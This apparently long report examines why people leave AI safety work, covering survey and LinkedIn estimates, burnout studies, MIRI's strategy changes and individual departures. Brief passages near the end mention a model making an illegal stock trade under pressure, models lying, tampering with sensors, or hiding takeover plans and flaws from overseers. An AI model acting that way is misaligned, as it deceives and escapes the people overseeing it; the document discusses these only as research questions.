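The 2024 survey is the best of these sources because it gives a response rate, which can be used to calculate how wrong the 78% could be. If the 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni, and about 85 did not respond. At least 56 alumni were in the field, so the true share was between about 36% (56 of 157, if no nonrespondents were in the field) and 90% (141 of 157, if all of them were).

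In general, the true share is

0.46 × 0.78 + 0.54 × *b*,

where *b* is the share of silent alumni who were still in the field.

| Silent alumni still in the field | True share of all alumni |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| A quarter | 49% |
| Half | 63% |
| 78%, the same as those who responded | 78% |
| All | 90% |

The lowest and highest values are 54 percentage points apart, which is the share who didn't respond. To narrow the range to ten points, MATS would have needed responses from 90% of its alumni.

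Neither extreme is believable, because some of the alumni who didn't respond had surely left, and others were presumably at a safety organization and too busy to fill in a form. People who had left the field had less reason to help a fellowship evaluate itself, so the true share still in the field was probably below 78%. It could have been 80% only if 82% of nonrespondents were in the field, slightly more than among respondents.

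West's manual search gives a rough idea of how much lower the true share might be. Of the 39 people missing from the Centre's records, 29 (74%) were still involved. If the same was true of the silent MATS alumni, about 76% of all alumni were in the field. That is probably a little optimistic, because West's group already had jobs and many MATS alumni were still looking for one. About 70% seems a reasonable central guess for these early cohorts, and 60% would not be surprising.

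The limits for the extension follow-up are almost as far apart. Between 31% and 81% of the whole group were working full-time on AI safety, depending on how many of the 18 fellows missing from the follow-up were doing so.

### Counting from LinkedIn profiles

Researchers can use LinkedIn profiles to estimate how many people leave without running a survey. In 2025, one researcher collected 647 profiles of former participants in nine AI safety and governance fellowships, including MATS, GovAI and ERA, and found in a preliminary count that about 80% were working in AI safety. The researcher made this estimate quickly, using AI tools and personal judgment without a formal definition of AI safety work, and advised readers to treat it as a rough indication.

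Its agreement with the MATS figure is weak confirmation. A third of the profiles were from MATS, and the other fellowships were mostly less selective, so their alumni might be expected to do worse. The researcher agreed that it would be surprising if all nine retained people as well as MATS did. The profiles also included current participants. About 11% of people had gone on to another fellowship, and anyone on a second one at the time could have counted as working in the field without having found a job in it.

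The bigger problem is that the search could only find people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. It found 218 people from MATS, about half of the 446 that MATS reports, and 84 from ERA, which runs a research fellowship in Cambridge. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* page reports more than 200 fellows. The researcher estimated that the profiles covered between a third and a half of all alumni.

A search for alumni misses people who don't mention the fellowship, just as a survey misses people who don't answer. If the search found half of all alumni and 80% of the people it found were in the field, the true share lies between 40% and 90%. If it found a third, the range is 27% to 93%.

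The missing alumni may be more or less likely than the others to still work in AI safety. A former fellow who now works in insurance may see no point in listing three months of AI safety research. One commenter suggested that someone senior in the field may also remove it, perhaps to get fewer messages from strangers. The commenter thought people who had left were more likely to omit it, which would make 80% too high. Profiles also go out of date. A researcher whose grant ended in March may still be listed as an independent researcher in October, partly to avoid showing a gap.

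LinkedIn would be more useful if the researcher started from a complete list of fellows, as West did with conference attendees, and searched for each of them. The researcher would then know which fellows had no profile and could find out about them by other means, such as asking a former mentor.

### Staff retention at frontier labs

No public figure for staff retention at frontier labs covers safety staff separately. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War* (2025) reports that, in data from the investment firm SignalFire, Anthropic stood out for keeping its employees. Shortly before, Meta had tried to recruit top researchers from several rivals with very large offers, which Anthropic declined to match. The data cover all of Anthropic's staff, from engineers to salespeople.

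Company-wide attrition figures reveal almost nothing about a small group within the company. According to an estimate Olson published in Bloomberg, safety staff made up about 3.4% of employees at four labs. If 30% of safety staff and 10% of everyone else left in a year, the overall rate would be 10.7% instead of 10%, a difference an outsider would not notice.

Length of service is an even poorer guide to how many people leave. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* reported an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that the median Anthropic employee had been there for about nine months. Kedrosky based this on the company's youth and rapid hiring, and Anthropic has not published a figure. Rapid hiring alone can produce a median that short, since a company that had doubled in size in nine months without losing anyone would have the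 same one. The median could also rise at a company that stopped hiring and lost half its staff, because the remaining employees' length of service would keep growing.

The labs could easily publish better figures by reporting how many of the people on their safety teams on 1 January were still on those teams a year later, how many had moved to other work at the company, and how many had left the company. They would not know where everyone who left had gone, so these figures would measure turnover more reliably than attrition from AI safety work.

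### A study that would settle the rate

A cohort study could settle most of these questions at modest cost. It would start with a list of everyone who held an AI safety job or grant on a single date, compiled from organizations' staff pages and funders' records. The organizers would ask each person for a long-term email address, the name of someone likely to know where they were, and permission to look them up later. Fellows would need a separate list that recorded when they finished the program and when they got their first job or grant, so that people who never entered the field were not counted as having left it.

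Before they see any results, the organizers should publish rules for how long someone can go without funding before counting as having left, and which jobs on a lab's training teams count as safety work. They would then contact everyone once a year for at least five years. They could ask people who ignore the full questionnaire a single question about their current work, and trace the rest through colleagues and public pages. Their report should give the number of people they couldn't trace each year, and the retention rates if all of those people had left and if all had stayed. If 5% were missing, the two rates would differ by only five percentage points.

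Some people will leave and return, and a study that stopped tracking them when they left would count them as lost for good. Others will cut back to two days a week, which would show up if a study recorded hours as well as jobs.

Part of this work could use existing records. MATS presumably still has the names of the 157 people in its first four programs, and looking up the 85 who did not respond to the survey might take someone a week. This would show what alumni are doing three to five years after finishing, and would be much more informative than another voluntary survey. MATS may already have done something similar to get its 80% figure, in which case publishing the method would help.

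The sample size a study needs depends on its purpose. With 500 people and an annual loss of 5%, about 25 would leave in the first year and about 113 over five years, which is enough to estimate the rate reasonably precisely. West calculated that detecting a fall in annual retention from 95% to 90% takes a sample of 185. Comparing two groups within the field takes more people. If exhausted people left at 10% a year and everyone else at 5%, a study would need about 430 people in each group to detect the difference reliably within a year. A longer study would need fewer, because more of them would have left by the end.

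## Whether burnout makes people leave

People who worry about burnout in AI safety often assume that it costs the field some of its workers. Their argument has four premises:

1. Burnout is common among people who work on AI safety.
2. It makes them more likely to quit their jobs.
3. Those who quit leave the field and don't just change employers.
4. Without burnout, they would have stayed.

Burnout might not lead a researcher to leave AI safety work. They could be exhausted for years without resigning, or resign and join another safety organization a month later.

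The evidence that burnout is common is suggestive but weak. Greenberg's finding that 59% had some experience of it came from volunteers working on several causes. *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*, a LessWrong post from November 2022, starts from the claim that Bay Area rationalists have a burnout problem, though its writer didn't know whether the problem was worse there than elsewhere. The argument matters only if a substantial minority of the field is burned out at any one time, which seems likely.

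### Burnout and quitting a job

Nobody appears to have followed AI safety workers to see whether those with burnout quit more often. The best evidence comes from healthcare, where a few researchers have measured burnout and then checked staff lists two or three years later.

*Estimating institutional physician turnover attributable to self-reported burnout and associated financial burden* (Hamidi, Bohman and colleagues, 2018) used a 2013 survey of 472 Stanford doctors and checked which of them still worked there in 2015. *Burnout and Health Care Workforce Turnover* (Willard-Grace, Knox and Huang, 2019) used a survey of 740 people in San Francisco primary care clinics and also checked who was still there later.

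| Group | Left, among the burned out | Left, among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford doctors, after two years | 21% | 10% |
| San Francisco clinicians, after two to three years | 33% | 25% |
| Other staff at the San Francisco clinics, after two to three years | 42% | 40% |

At Stanford, burned-out doctors were about twice as likely to leave as those who were not burned out (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 3.3 times). The difference remained after Hamidi and colleagues adjusted for working hours, sleep problems, anxiety and depression. They could not adjust for age because they had removed personal details to protect the doctors' privacy. Only about a third of the medical staff answered the survey.

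Most departures at Stanford had nothing to do with burnout, even though doctors who reported it were about twice as likely to leave. Of the 61 doctors who left, 35 had not reported burnout. Of the 123 who had, 97 were still there two years later. If the burned-out doctors had left at the same rate as the others, about 12 of them would have left instead of 26. Burnout could explain about 14 of the 61 departures, or a little under a quarter, even if it caused the whole difference.

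The San Francisco study had a response rate of about 90%, so self-selection was less of a problem. Burned-out clinicians left more often than other clinicians, but the difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for factors such as length of service, and then only barely. Among nurses, medical assistants and receptionists, burnout made almost no difference to whether they left. Willard-Grace and colleagues suggest that better jobs, housing costs and commuting may matter more for these staff. Many AI safety workers live in the same expensive region.

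The studies disagree about which part of burnout predicts leaving. In San Francisco, cynicism predicted which clinicians would leave and exhaustion did not, though the two estimates were close. But Hamidi and colleagues cite a study at another academic medical center in which exhaustion was the strongest predictor and detachment from patients had no effect. *Emotional exhaustion as a predictor of job performance and voluntary turnover* (1998) followed 52 social welfare workers for a year and also linked exhaustion to quitting, though exhaustion was unrelated to job satisfaction. A committed AI safety researcher may be exhausted long before becoming cynical, and it isn't clear from these studies whether such a person is at much risk of quitting.

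Meta-analyses also find a modest link. *Born to burnout* (Swider and Zimmerman, 2010) found that the three dimensions of burnout together had a correlation of 0.33 with turnover, accounting for about 11% of the variation in who left. Even a much weaker correlation can represent a real difference in risk. In the Stanford figures, burned-out doctors left at twice the rate of the others, but the correlation works out to only about 0.15 because most doctors in both groups stayed.

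None of these studies shows that burnout caused the departures. An incompetent manager could both exhaust people and make them quit, and a week's holiday might then relieve the exhaustion without changing anyone's decision. Causation could also run the other way, since someone who has already decided to leave may stop caring about the job. An experiment that reduced burnout in some teams but not others, then compared how many people quit, would provide much stronger evidence.

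### Wanting to leave and leaving

Burnout predicts intending to leave much better than it predicts leaving. At Stanford, 59% of the burned-out doctors said they intended to leave within two years, compared with 18% of the rest, a gap of 41 percentage points. The gap in actual departures was 11 points. A study that treated intentions as departures would have overstated the effect of burnout by a factor of 3.7.

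Intending to leave still predicted departure, though imperfectly. About 25% of the doctors who intended to leave had left Stanford two years later, compared with 8% of those who did not intend to. Of the 59 leavers whose intentions were known, 26 had not planned to go. Depression predicted the intention to leave but not departure, perhaps because some depressed people want a new job but lack the energy to look for one.

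*An Exploration into the Predictors of Turnover in the Healthcare Field* (Nei, 2011) pooled 124 studies, mostly of nurses. Exhaustion had a correlation of 0.48 with intending to leave an employer, and intending to leave had a correlation of 0.32 with voluntarily leaving. If exhaustion affected departures only through intentions, its correlation with leaving would be the product of the two, about 0.15. Nei gives no direct figure for exhaustion and leaving, but job strain, a related measure, had a correlation of 0.37 with intending to leave and only 0.04 with leaving.

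These results are a reason not to count the 45% of Greenberg's respondents who had considered cutting back or leaving as future departures. Even if all of them had firmly intended to quit and then behaved like the Stanford doctors, only about 11% of the sample would have left within two years as a result. Considering a change is also a weaker commitment than intending one.

### Quitting a job and leaving the field

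The medical studies measured turnover rather than attrition from the profession. A Stanford surgeon who moved to a hospital in Seattle counted as having left, and so did a San Francisco clinician who gave up seeing patients to become a manager. *VA physicians intent to leave and correlations to drivers of burnout* distinguishes better between the places doctors planned to go. Of 16,363 doctors in the health system for American veterans, 5.8% planned to look for another job within the system, 9.3% planned to leave it, and 5% planned to retire. Burnout raised the odds of all three. Many of those planning to leave the system presumably meant to practise medicine elsewhere. Of 13 doctors interviewed separately after quitting an American practice network, six had moved to new positions and three had retired.

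Doctors have strong reasons to stay in medicine, since they spent a decade training for it and few of their skills are useful elsewhere. A machine-learning researcher who works on safety can take a well-paid job outside safety and use most of the same skills. The field also has few employers, and many of them depend on the same funders. People who quit AI safety jobs may therefore be more likely to leave their field than doctors who quit their jobs, but no one has measured this.

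As a rough estimate, suppose 1,000 people work in the field, 300 of them are burned out, and people quit at the Stanford rates. Over two years, 63 of the burned-out people and 70 of the others would quit, and burnout would account for 33 of the 133 departures. If half of those 33 left the field, the loss would be about 16 people in two years, or 0.8% of the workforce a year. If 59% of the workforce were burned out, the loss would be about 1.6% a year. The share leaving the field is a guess, and AI safety may differ from Stanford, but both estimates are well below the total loss of about 5% a year among staff of effective altruist organizations in 2020–21.

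Some people in AI safety change employers without leaving the field. In *I'm never satisfied*, an employee of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) describes leaving after more than nine years. The writer joined at 21, and their work ranged from hiring to forecasting when advanced AI would arrive. They would commit fully to a project for 6 to 18 months, lose faith in it, and then spend two to four months hating their work and looking for something better. They took a four-month leave, but it did not help.

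The writer then did risk assessment at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and for the first time had a close team working on the same thing. The writer could talk through doubts with a co-author, and the work became much easier. The cycle of doubt continued, but an experienced person stayed in the field. A different way of working had helped, and the long break had not provided that.

Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines, an AI lab, in 2026 after months of illness, writing that the stress and workload were more than her health could sustain. The Next Web reported that she had wanted something more predictable, but her next job was in another demanding field, recursive self-improvement, which is the use of AI to build better AI. Her work at Thinking Machines was not in AI safety, so her case shows only that exhaustion can make someone leave a demanding job, even if they go straight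 to another.

One participant in a 2026 program in Berkeley may have come closer to leaving the field because of burnout. The program, the Generator Residency, was run by Kairos and Constellation and brought together 27 people for three months to work on projects such as workshops and support for university groups, according to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*. Another resident later wrote that the participant had arrived with good connections and was fairly sure of making a major life change to work in the field, but burned out quickly, moved back towards a more conventional path and gave up some of the AI safety work they had already been doing.

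Workload alone did not seem to explain it. The person already had trouble separating work from the rest of life, and in Berkeley people talked about AI over lunch, with housemates and at evening events. A senior program manager suggested to the other resident that people in the field can burn out without working especially long hours, because the stakes make it hard to justify stopping.

The account is second-hand and doesn't include the participant's own explanation. It is also a borderline case of attrition, because a three-month residency is closer to training than to a first job.

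### Möhn's four years

The most detailed public account of leaving doesn't mention burnout. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), Richard Möhn describes four years of trying to become an alignment researcher, someone who works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Möhn had a bachelor's degree in computer science and lived in Kagoshima, in the far south of Japan.

In April 2016 he became a research student at Kagoshima University, where he studied what happens when people interrupt AI systems that learn by trial and error. He spent much of that year applying for jobs and internships at alignment organizations. In 2017 he began working part-time to support himself and started a programming project to persuade BERI, a nonprofit that supports work on existential risk, to hire him. The next year he applied to Ought, a research organization. It turned him down, though he contributed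 improvements to one of its programs.

Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, was the first to fund Möhn's research itself, supporting him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn left his part-time job, wrote software for one of Christiano's ideas, drew up 23 possible research projects, and chose one to work on. He also studied basic machine learning for the third time. By his own account, his results were not obviously good enough for Christiano to continue the funding.

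He then applied to two funds connected with effective altruism, and both rejected him. AI Safety Camp, a program where small teams do research together, had accepted him for its 2020 session in Toronto and chosen his proposal for one of the teams. But he could not cover his living expenses during the camp, which ran from March to May. He had decided he needed $5,000 a month, including social insurance and savings for periods without a grant. In March 2020 he announced that he was leaving.

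Losing his funding was the immediate cause, but Möhn traces it to other problems. He lived far from where alignment researchers work, so he did not meet people who might have vouched for him to funders. For family reasons, he did not want to move, and he knew of no alignment organization that would hire him remotely. He thought he knew less mathematics and machine learning than most young researchers in the field. He also admitted to wasting time, a problem he had solved only weeks before the money ran out.

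In later notes, Möhn put more weight on flaws in his own strategy. He wrote that his biggest mistake was probably chasing results and jobs from the beginning instead of spending 2016 to 2018 learning machine learning properly. Nine months after leaving, he added that he should have kept his projects in one area, because switching subjects had forced him to start from scratch each time.

Möhn thought he could return by working part-time, filling the gaps in his knowledge and applying again, but he didn't feel like it. After four years of doing what he thought he should, he wanted to do something fun, such as developing software. He liked knowing whether a program worked, whereas he always doubted that his research was useful. He describes no exhaustion, got about eight and a half hours of sleep a night, made time for sports and studying Japanese, and said that everyone had treated him well.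 His account also includes long effort, little reward and hardly any feedback, which could be read as signs of burnout.

In January 2020 another grant would probably have kept him in the field, at least for a while. By March he had decided to look for work he enjoyed, and a grant might not have been enough. He still kept some connection to the field, coordinating applications for the next AI Safety Camp from October 2020 to January 2021.

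### Whether people would otherwise have stayed

Someone who burned out and left might have left anyway. In the November 2022 LessWrong discussion, one commenter was glad to have given up on AI safety for a relaxed, well-paid job in practical machine learning, and wished they had done it sooner. They thought they had not been good enough at the research, and that pushing more people into the field would make more people suffer. Shorter hours or a therapist might have made their time in the field less miserable without persuading them to stay, and it is hard to argue that they should have stayed.

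Another commenter in the same discussion had almost the opposite experience. At a workshop in 2015, a senior member of the community told them that they were probably not smart enough for alignment research. The commenter, who had been studying mathematics and computer science for about two hours a day for nearly seven months, found this very disheartening. Other senior people encouraged them to continue, and they did. Two years later, the person who had discouraged them admitted being wrong. Encouragement seems to have kept the commenter going, so at least some people who leave because they doubt their ability might have stayed if they had received more of it.

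People who leave can also return. A commenter on *Enjoy the process*, a LessWrong post about mental health in AI safety, described staying away from the field for a few years after burning out. They had kept thinking about AI safety and were coming back to help build infrastructure for various projects, with a list of ways to make the work more enjoyable. When someone returns like this, the field loses a few years of their work, and a part-time role or an easy way to return might reduce that loss.

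### Several causes at once

The table sorts these accounts and two others by stated cause. In the first, an EA Forum commenter mentions a career adviser's departure while describing how hard it is for experienced professionals to enter the field. The second, *Changing the world for the worse*, is by someone who quit a job at an effective altruist organization in the month FTX collapsed. It is unclear whether that job was AI safety work.

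| Person | Stated causes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Möhn | Money, location, family, gaps in skills | Left, then helped to run a program |
| Generator resident | Exhaustion, no life outside work | Returned to a more conventional path |
| Former Open Philanthropy employee | Self-doubt, working alone | Moved to another organization in the field |
| Commenter in machine learning | Doubts about own ability, unhappiness | Left and was relieved |
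| Career adviser | Family, need to earn more | Was leaving the field |
| Commenter under *Enjoy the process* | Exhaustion | Left for a few years, then began to return |
| Former employee of an effective altruist organization | Exhaustion, disillusionment | Left and did not return |

Six of the seven accounts give more than one cause, and the exception is a single comment. The causes made each other worse. Möhn stayed in Kagoshima because of his family, and he met few researchers there, which made it harder to get a grant. The Open Philanthropy employee's doubts were harder to bear without close collaborators. It may be pointless to ask which cause was the real one in such cases, because removing any one cause could have changed the outcome. A remote job might have kept Möhn in the field even if he had never moved or caught up on mathematics.

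Exhaustion appears in three of the seven accounts, and in two of those the person also gave another reason for leaving. Seven accounts found online can't show how common each cause is, but they suggest that a program aimed only at stress would miss many of the people who leave.

Bad management is missing from the table, although people still in the field often complain about it. The resident who wrote about the Generator Residency reported that unclear expectations and poor communication from more senior people surprised several participants. In a LessWrong discussion of burnout, one commenter blamed jobs with a lot of pressure and little power, management or support. Another had heard people justify not fixing poor conditions by saying that AI risk is an emergency. The people who left may have had decent managers, or they may have kept quiet about bad ones because they needed references.

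### Who writes about leaving

People who publish accounts of leaving tend to like writing and to have a message for others. In his full title, Möhn urges readers to stay in alignment even though he is leaving, and the post became his most popular on LessWrong. *Changing the world for the worse* is partly an argument against trying to have a large impact without being sure it will be good. The resident and the career adviser are in the table only because someone else mentioned them.

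Burnout makes this bias worse, because writing a long post takes energy and admitting to exhaustion in public might put off a future employer. People who recover are more likely to write about it than people who are still ill, so public accounts may make recovery look more common than it is. But online discussions draw attention to especially unhappy cases, which has the opposite effect, and a collection of posts can't show which bias is stronger.

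People may also give a different reason in public. When writing a goodbye message, the Open Philanthropy employee first thought of saying that they had failed for years to add anything of value. The message they sent instead sincerely praised the organization's work, so a researcher who had only that message would have learned nothing about why they left.

People's explanations for leaving can also change over time. *Changing the world for the worse* describes its writer as "just burned out and disillusioned" when they quit. For years afterwards, the writer thought they had quit to be happy, and felt guilty about it. After talking to a friend, they concluded that they had not wanted to seek a big impact without being certain it would be positive. Each explanation could be partly true. A survey might have recorded burnout in the first month and a moral objection several years later.

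Burnout can be hard to recognize because reduced effectiveness is one of its signs. A researcher who has slept badly for six months and can't finish a paper may conclude that they were never good enough, and so report poor fit as the reason for leaving. Conversely, someone who left because of poor fit may report burnout because it is easier to say than "I wasn't very good at it", especially among friends who all know someone who has burned out.

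Interviewers can avoid some of these problems by seeking out people who left instead of waiting for them to write. In *Exploring burnout and staff turnover among acute care nurses and physicians*, Snyder, White and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with nurses and doctors who had left direct patient care after working in it during the pandemic, and asked why they had left and what would have to change for them to return. Fellowships could ask the same questions of former fellows, including those who never answer surveys. Interviewing a partner or an old friend would also help, because they may remember months of bad sleep before a resignation that the former fellow now attributes to money.

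## Leaving over doubts about the research

People who lose faith in AI safety research may hold opposite views of the danger. One researcher may give up because alignment looks too hard to solve before companies build superhuman AI. Another may think alignment is solvable but that most researchers are working on the wrong problems. A third may believe that current methods have nearly solved it, or that AI companies will finish the work without extra help.

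People with different doubts might all tick "doubts about the research" on an exit questionnaire, but no single remedy would suit them all. News of rapid progress might persuade a pessimist to stay but give an optimist another reason to leave. More money for popular projects would not keep someone who thinks those projects are misdirected.

| Belief | What might change the person's mind | Safety work that would still make sense |
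|---|---|---|
| Alignment is too hard to solve in time | Faster research, or slower AI development | Persuading governments to slow AI down |
| The field is working on the wrong things | Signs that popular methods still work on much stronger models | Research on the neglected problems |
| Alignment is nearly solved, or will happen anyway | New models that misbehave in ways current methods can't fix | Checking that the methods keep working, or preventing misuse |

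People who hold any of these beliefs can still find something to do in AI safety, so they don't have to leave the field. Several well-known doubters have stayed and changed projects or employers.

### How MIRI lost hope in its research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is probably the best-documented example of people deciding that alignment is too hard to solve in time. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI changed course for the first time and turned to alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, the mathematical study of systems that reason and pursue goals.

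In 2017 MIRI began a new, mostly secret program to find a basis for AI that would be easier to align and wouldn't rely on gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments by which today's models learn. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Soares didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult or the theory was flawed. But they thought they were moving too slowly, given how soon advanced AI might arrive, and preferred to look for a plan with a real chance of working.

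People at MIRI had no obvious alternative to the 2017 research, because they were just as pessimistic about most other people's proposals. Some research staff left for different work because their skills had suited the projects MIRI was dropping. Others tried to rescue the 2017 research or started new experiments. MIRI gave no numbers for any of these groups. An employee commenting on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser still thought the failed research push had been the right bet, although it had produced essentially nothing.

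MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans. In 2023 it made policy its main objective, hoping that governments would agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It put more effort into public communication to support this goal and continued research at a lower priority. MIRI's leaders had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and had found politicians and the public more receptive to warnings about extinction than they expected. By December 2025, when it launched its first fundraiser in six years, MIRI's work centered on Yudkowsky and Soares's bestselling book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (MIRI, 2025).

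A researcher who moved into policy would have stayed in the field, but the move would have been demanding for someone hired for mathematics. One commenter wondered whether staff recruited for their technical knowledge and optimism about alignment could switch to persuading politicians. Lisa Thiergart, who contributed to the strategy update, dissented in a footnote. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer term and wanted more of it to support safety standards.

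Some researchers eventually lost their jobs because of the change. MIRI (2024) announced in its June newsletter that it would part with the Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky had sponsored the team but no longer expected this kind of work to produce significant results in time. MIRI had considered giving the team a different focus, or letting it operate independently under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own funding, but decided against both.

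A commenter on the newsletter found this odd, arguing that if MIRI wanted a pause in AI development, the point must be to use the extra time for research like this. MIRI's leaders, Soares and Yudkowsky, thought humanity should first enhance human intelligence and let smarter people work on alignment. This is only a partial answer, because it depends on another technology arriving, and the commenter argued that those smarter people would still want as much earlier research as possible.

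Abram Demski, a member of the team, still believed in the research but had to leave because Demski's employers doubted it. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski describes losing much of the first half of the year to discussions about the team's future, and then to grant and job applications. After more than a month without a job, Demski had no funding but planned to continue the same research, and invited readers to support it through monthly donations.

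### Where MIRI's researchers went

MIRI has not published a list of former researchers and their current jobs, but some are easy to trace.

| Researcher | After MIRI | Still in AI safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Buck Shlegeris | Joined Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, in mid-2021 and became its chief executive | Yes |
| Evan Hubinger | Joined Anthropic in 2023 to work on safety | Yes |
| Thomas Kwa | In 2023, looked for projects with clearer results | Intended to stay |
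| Abram Demski | In 2024, continued the same research and looked for funding | Intended to stay |
| Edward Kmett | Became head of software at Groq, an AI chip company | Probably not |

These five cases don't establish a retention rate, because people who stay in the field are easier to find. They also don't show that all five left because of MIRI's pessimism. Redwood Research's page *Buck Shlegeris* gives no reason for his move, and MIRI had helped set up an office for Redwood and often sent it applicants. Hubinger wrote under *Why I'm joining Anthropic* that he had nothing against MIRI, and when asked for criticism, he mainly said that it should hire more researchers.

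Kmett is the most likely case of attrition, though his LessWrong profile suggests that he saw some connection between the job and his earlier work. The chips were already speeding up AI, and he wanted to make them more useful for systems that people can reason about. If a job is classified by its main content, writing software for AI chips is capabilities work.

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), a conversation on LessWrong, gives a clearer account of how doubts developed. Kwa describes joining MIRI in September 2022 to work with a small team under Soares. The team typically examined a problem, found it intractable or not quite what they wanted, and abandoned it after a few days to months. Soares talked to them for about four hours a day, but only one week in six. He kept many of his ideas from them because he thought the ideas could help people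 build more powerful AI.

By March 2023 Kwa had realized that the project wasn't producing enough concrete problems to work on, and went part-time. Six months later Kwa left MIRI, frustrated with the process and unimpressed by the results. Shlegeris had recently pointed out flaws in the team's plan, and Kwa said that hearing them earlier would have meant leaving earlier. That would have given Kwa several more months to work on more promising research. Kwa then looked for work in interpretability or in control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if their goals are bad.

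### Wentworth's argument about easy problems

Kwa moved towards problems with quicker feedback. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that too many people have made this kind of choice. Wentworth compares the field to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth argues that most researchers work on problems where they can make progress, whether or not those problems matter for human survival.

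Part of Wentworth's argument is about who stays. He imagines two graduates, Alice and Bob, who each get a fellowship or a short grant. Alice works on getting an AI system to reveal what it knows, even when the evidence people can see is misleading. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to policy research. In other versions, she carries on until she burns out or her funders notice that she has no results. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other, gets some modest results and keeps his funding. Nobody can easily measure whether those results make humanity safer, so funders reward visible results.

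If people working on hard problems leave at a higher rate than people working on easy ones, the field could shift toward easy problems even if nobody in it changed their mind. Suppose, using invented rates, that 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and that each year 60% of the first group and 90% of the second remain. After three years, about 11 people would be working on hard problems and 36 on easy ones, so the share working on hard problems would have fallen from half to less than a quarter. Fellowship programs could check this idea by comparing the later careers of alumni who chose different subjects.

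Wentworth also thinks that people avoid hard problems even before anyone rewards them for it. Carol, another invented researcher, starts on Alice's problem and notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders how to manage without reliable sensors, has no idea where to begin, and turns to something easier. Later she justifies the switch, for example by saying that a simplified problem is a useful step or that future AI systems will solve the rest.

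Wentworth says something similar happens at company level, where a chief executive who wants to win the race to build advanced AI will prefer advisers whose views allow the company to keep racing. He also blames university EA groups for bringing in fairly ordinary science students who can't see a way into the hardest problems. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the skills of a physicist a few years past a PhD, and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing one.

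Wentworth assumes that most of the field is avoiding the hard problems, and apologizes to researchers for being unfair to them. The account of Carol is also difficult to test, because any defense of her project can count as another rationalization. The account of Alice and Bob is stronger, but Wentworth concedes that easy problems could still be the right ones.

The best reply is that AI may improve gradually enough for researchers to learn from easier problems first. Jan Leike, who leads a large alignment team at Anthropic, argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that safeguards can develop step by step along with the models. Rohin Shah, who leads safety and alignment research on advanced AI at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that the bigger challenge was putting safety work into practice inside a company. He wanted more practical research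 that companies would use. If Leike and Shah are right, Bob may be doing what the field needs, but his results could be reassuring and useless if a model can hide a serious flaw until it is too powerful to correct.

Kwa's experience supports Wentworth's claim that people struggle to make progress on the hard problems, but Kwa also learned very little from abandoning one intractable direction after another. Kwa concluded that a research problem must be both solvable and relevant, and that choosing one takes years of experience. Someone with Wentworth's doubts could reasonably leave a popular project for a neglected one, but would need a mentor and a funder willing to wait.

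### Researchers who think alignment is nearly solved

Adrià Garriga-Alonso left FAR.AI, a safety research organization, in December 2025. He told Transformer that there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work, because current strategies would be enough. He had once been much more worried, warning in a profile for the Future of Life Institute that humanity would probably lose control of its future if the methods for aligning AI didn't improve.

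Garriga-Alonso set out his new view in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, arguing that models absorb human values from the text they learn from, and that further training readily strengthens the good ones. In one experiment he discusses, a model acting as a stock trader made an illegal trade after a manager pressured it. This behavior almost disappeared when the instructions strongly discouraged it and became nearly universal when they encouraged it. He took this to mean the model had been trying to do what its users seemed to want. In another experiment, researchers trained a model against a lie detector and reduced its rate of lying from 25% to 5%.

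He thought the biggest objection was that models might behave well only because they were too weak to take over. He answered that they were also too weak to hide plans for a takeover in their written reasoning, and nobody had found any there. That answer depends on the abilities of the models available in 2025. A more capable model might behave well for the same good reasons, or might be better at hiding bad ones, and nobody could tell which from its written reasoning alone.

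Garriga-Alonso described himself as fairly but not fully convinced, and still wanted developers to take the obvious precautions. He suggested that people could turn to other problems, including animal suffering, the welfare of AI systems and bioterrorism. He himself left his employer but stayed in the field. According to his mentor profile at MATS, he is an independent researcher looking for two fellows. The profile describes alignment as solved for current kinds of model and proposes work on future ones that keep learning after their release. His resignation was therefore turnover, though someone who saw the news of it could easily have counted him as a loss to AI safety.

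David Dalrymple ran a program on AI safeguards at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. In January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. Transformer reports that he had found current models better aligned than he expected.

Dalrymple had already changed his program's plans for another reason. General AI models had improved faster than expected, he explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), so the program would stop investing in specialized AI systems to use its tools and would extend the tools themselves. He left ARIA in April 2026 to pursue a different approach to alignment, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. He was still working on the problem even though that source puts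 his estimate of the danger at 5%, about a seventh of what it had been.

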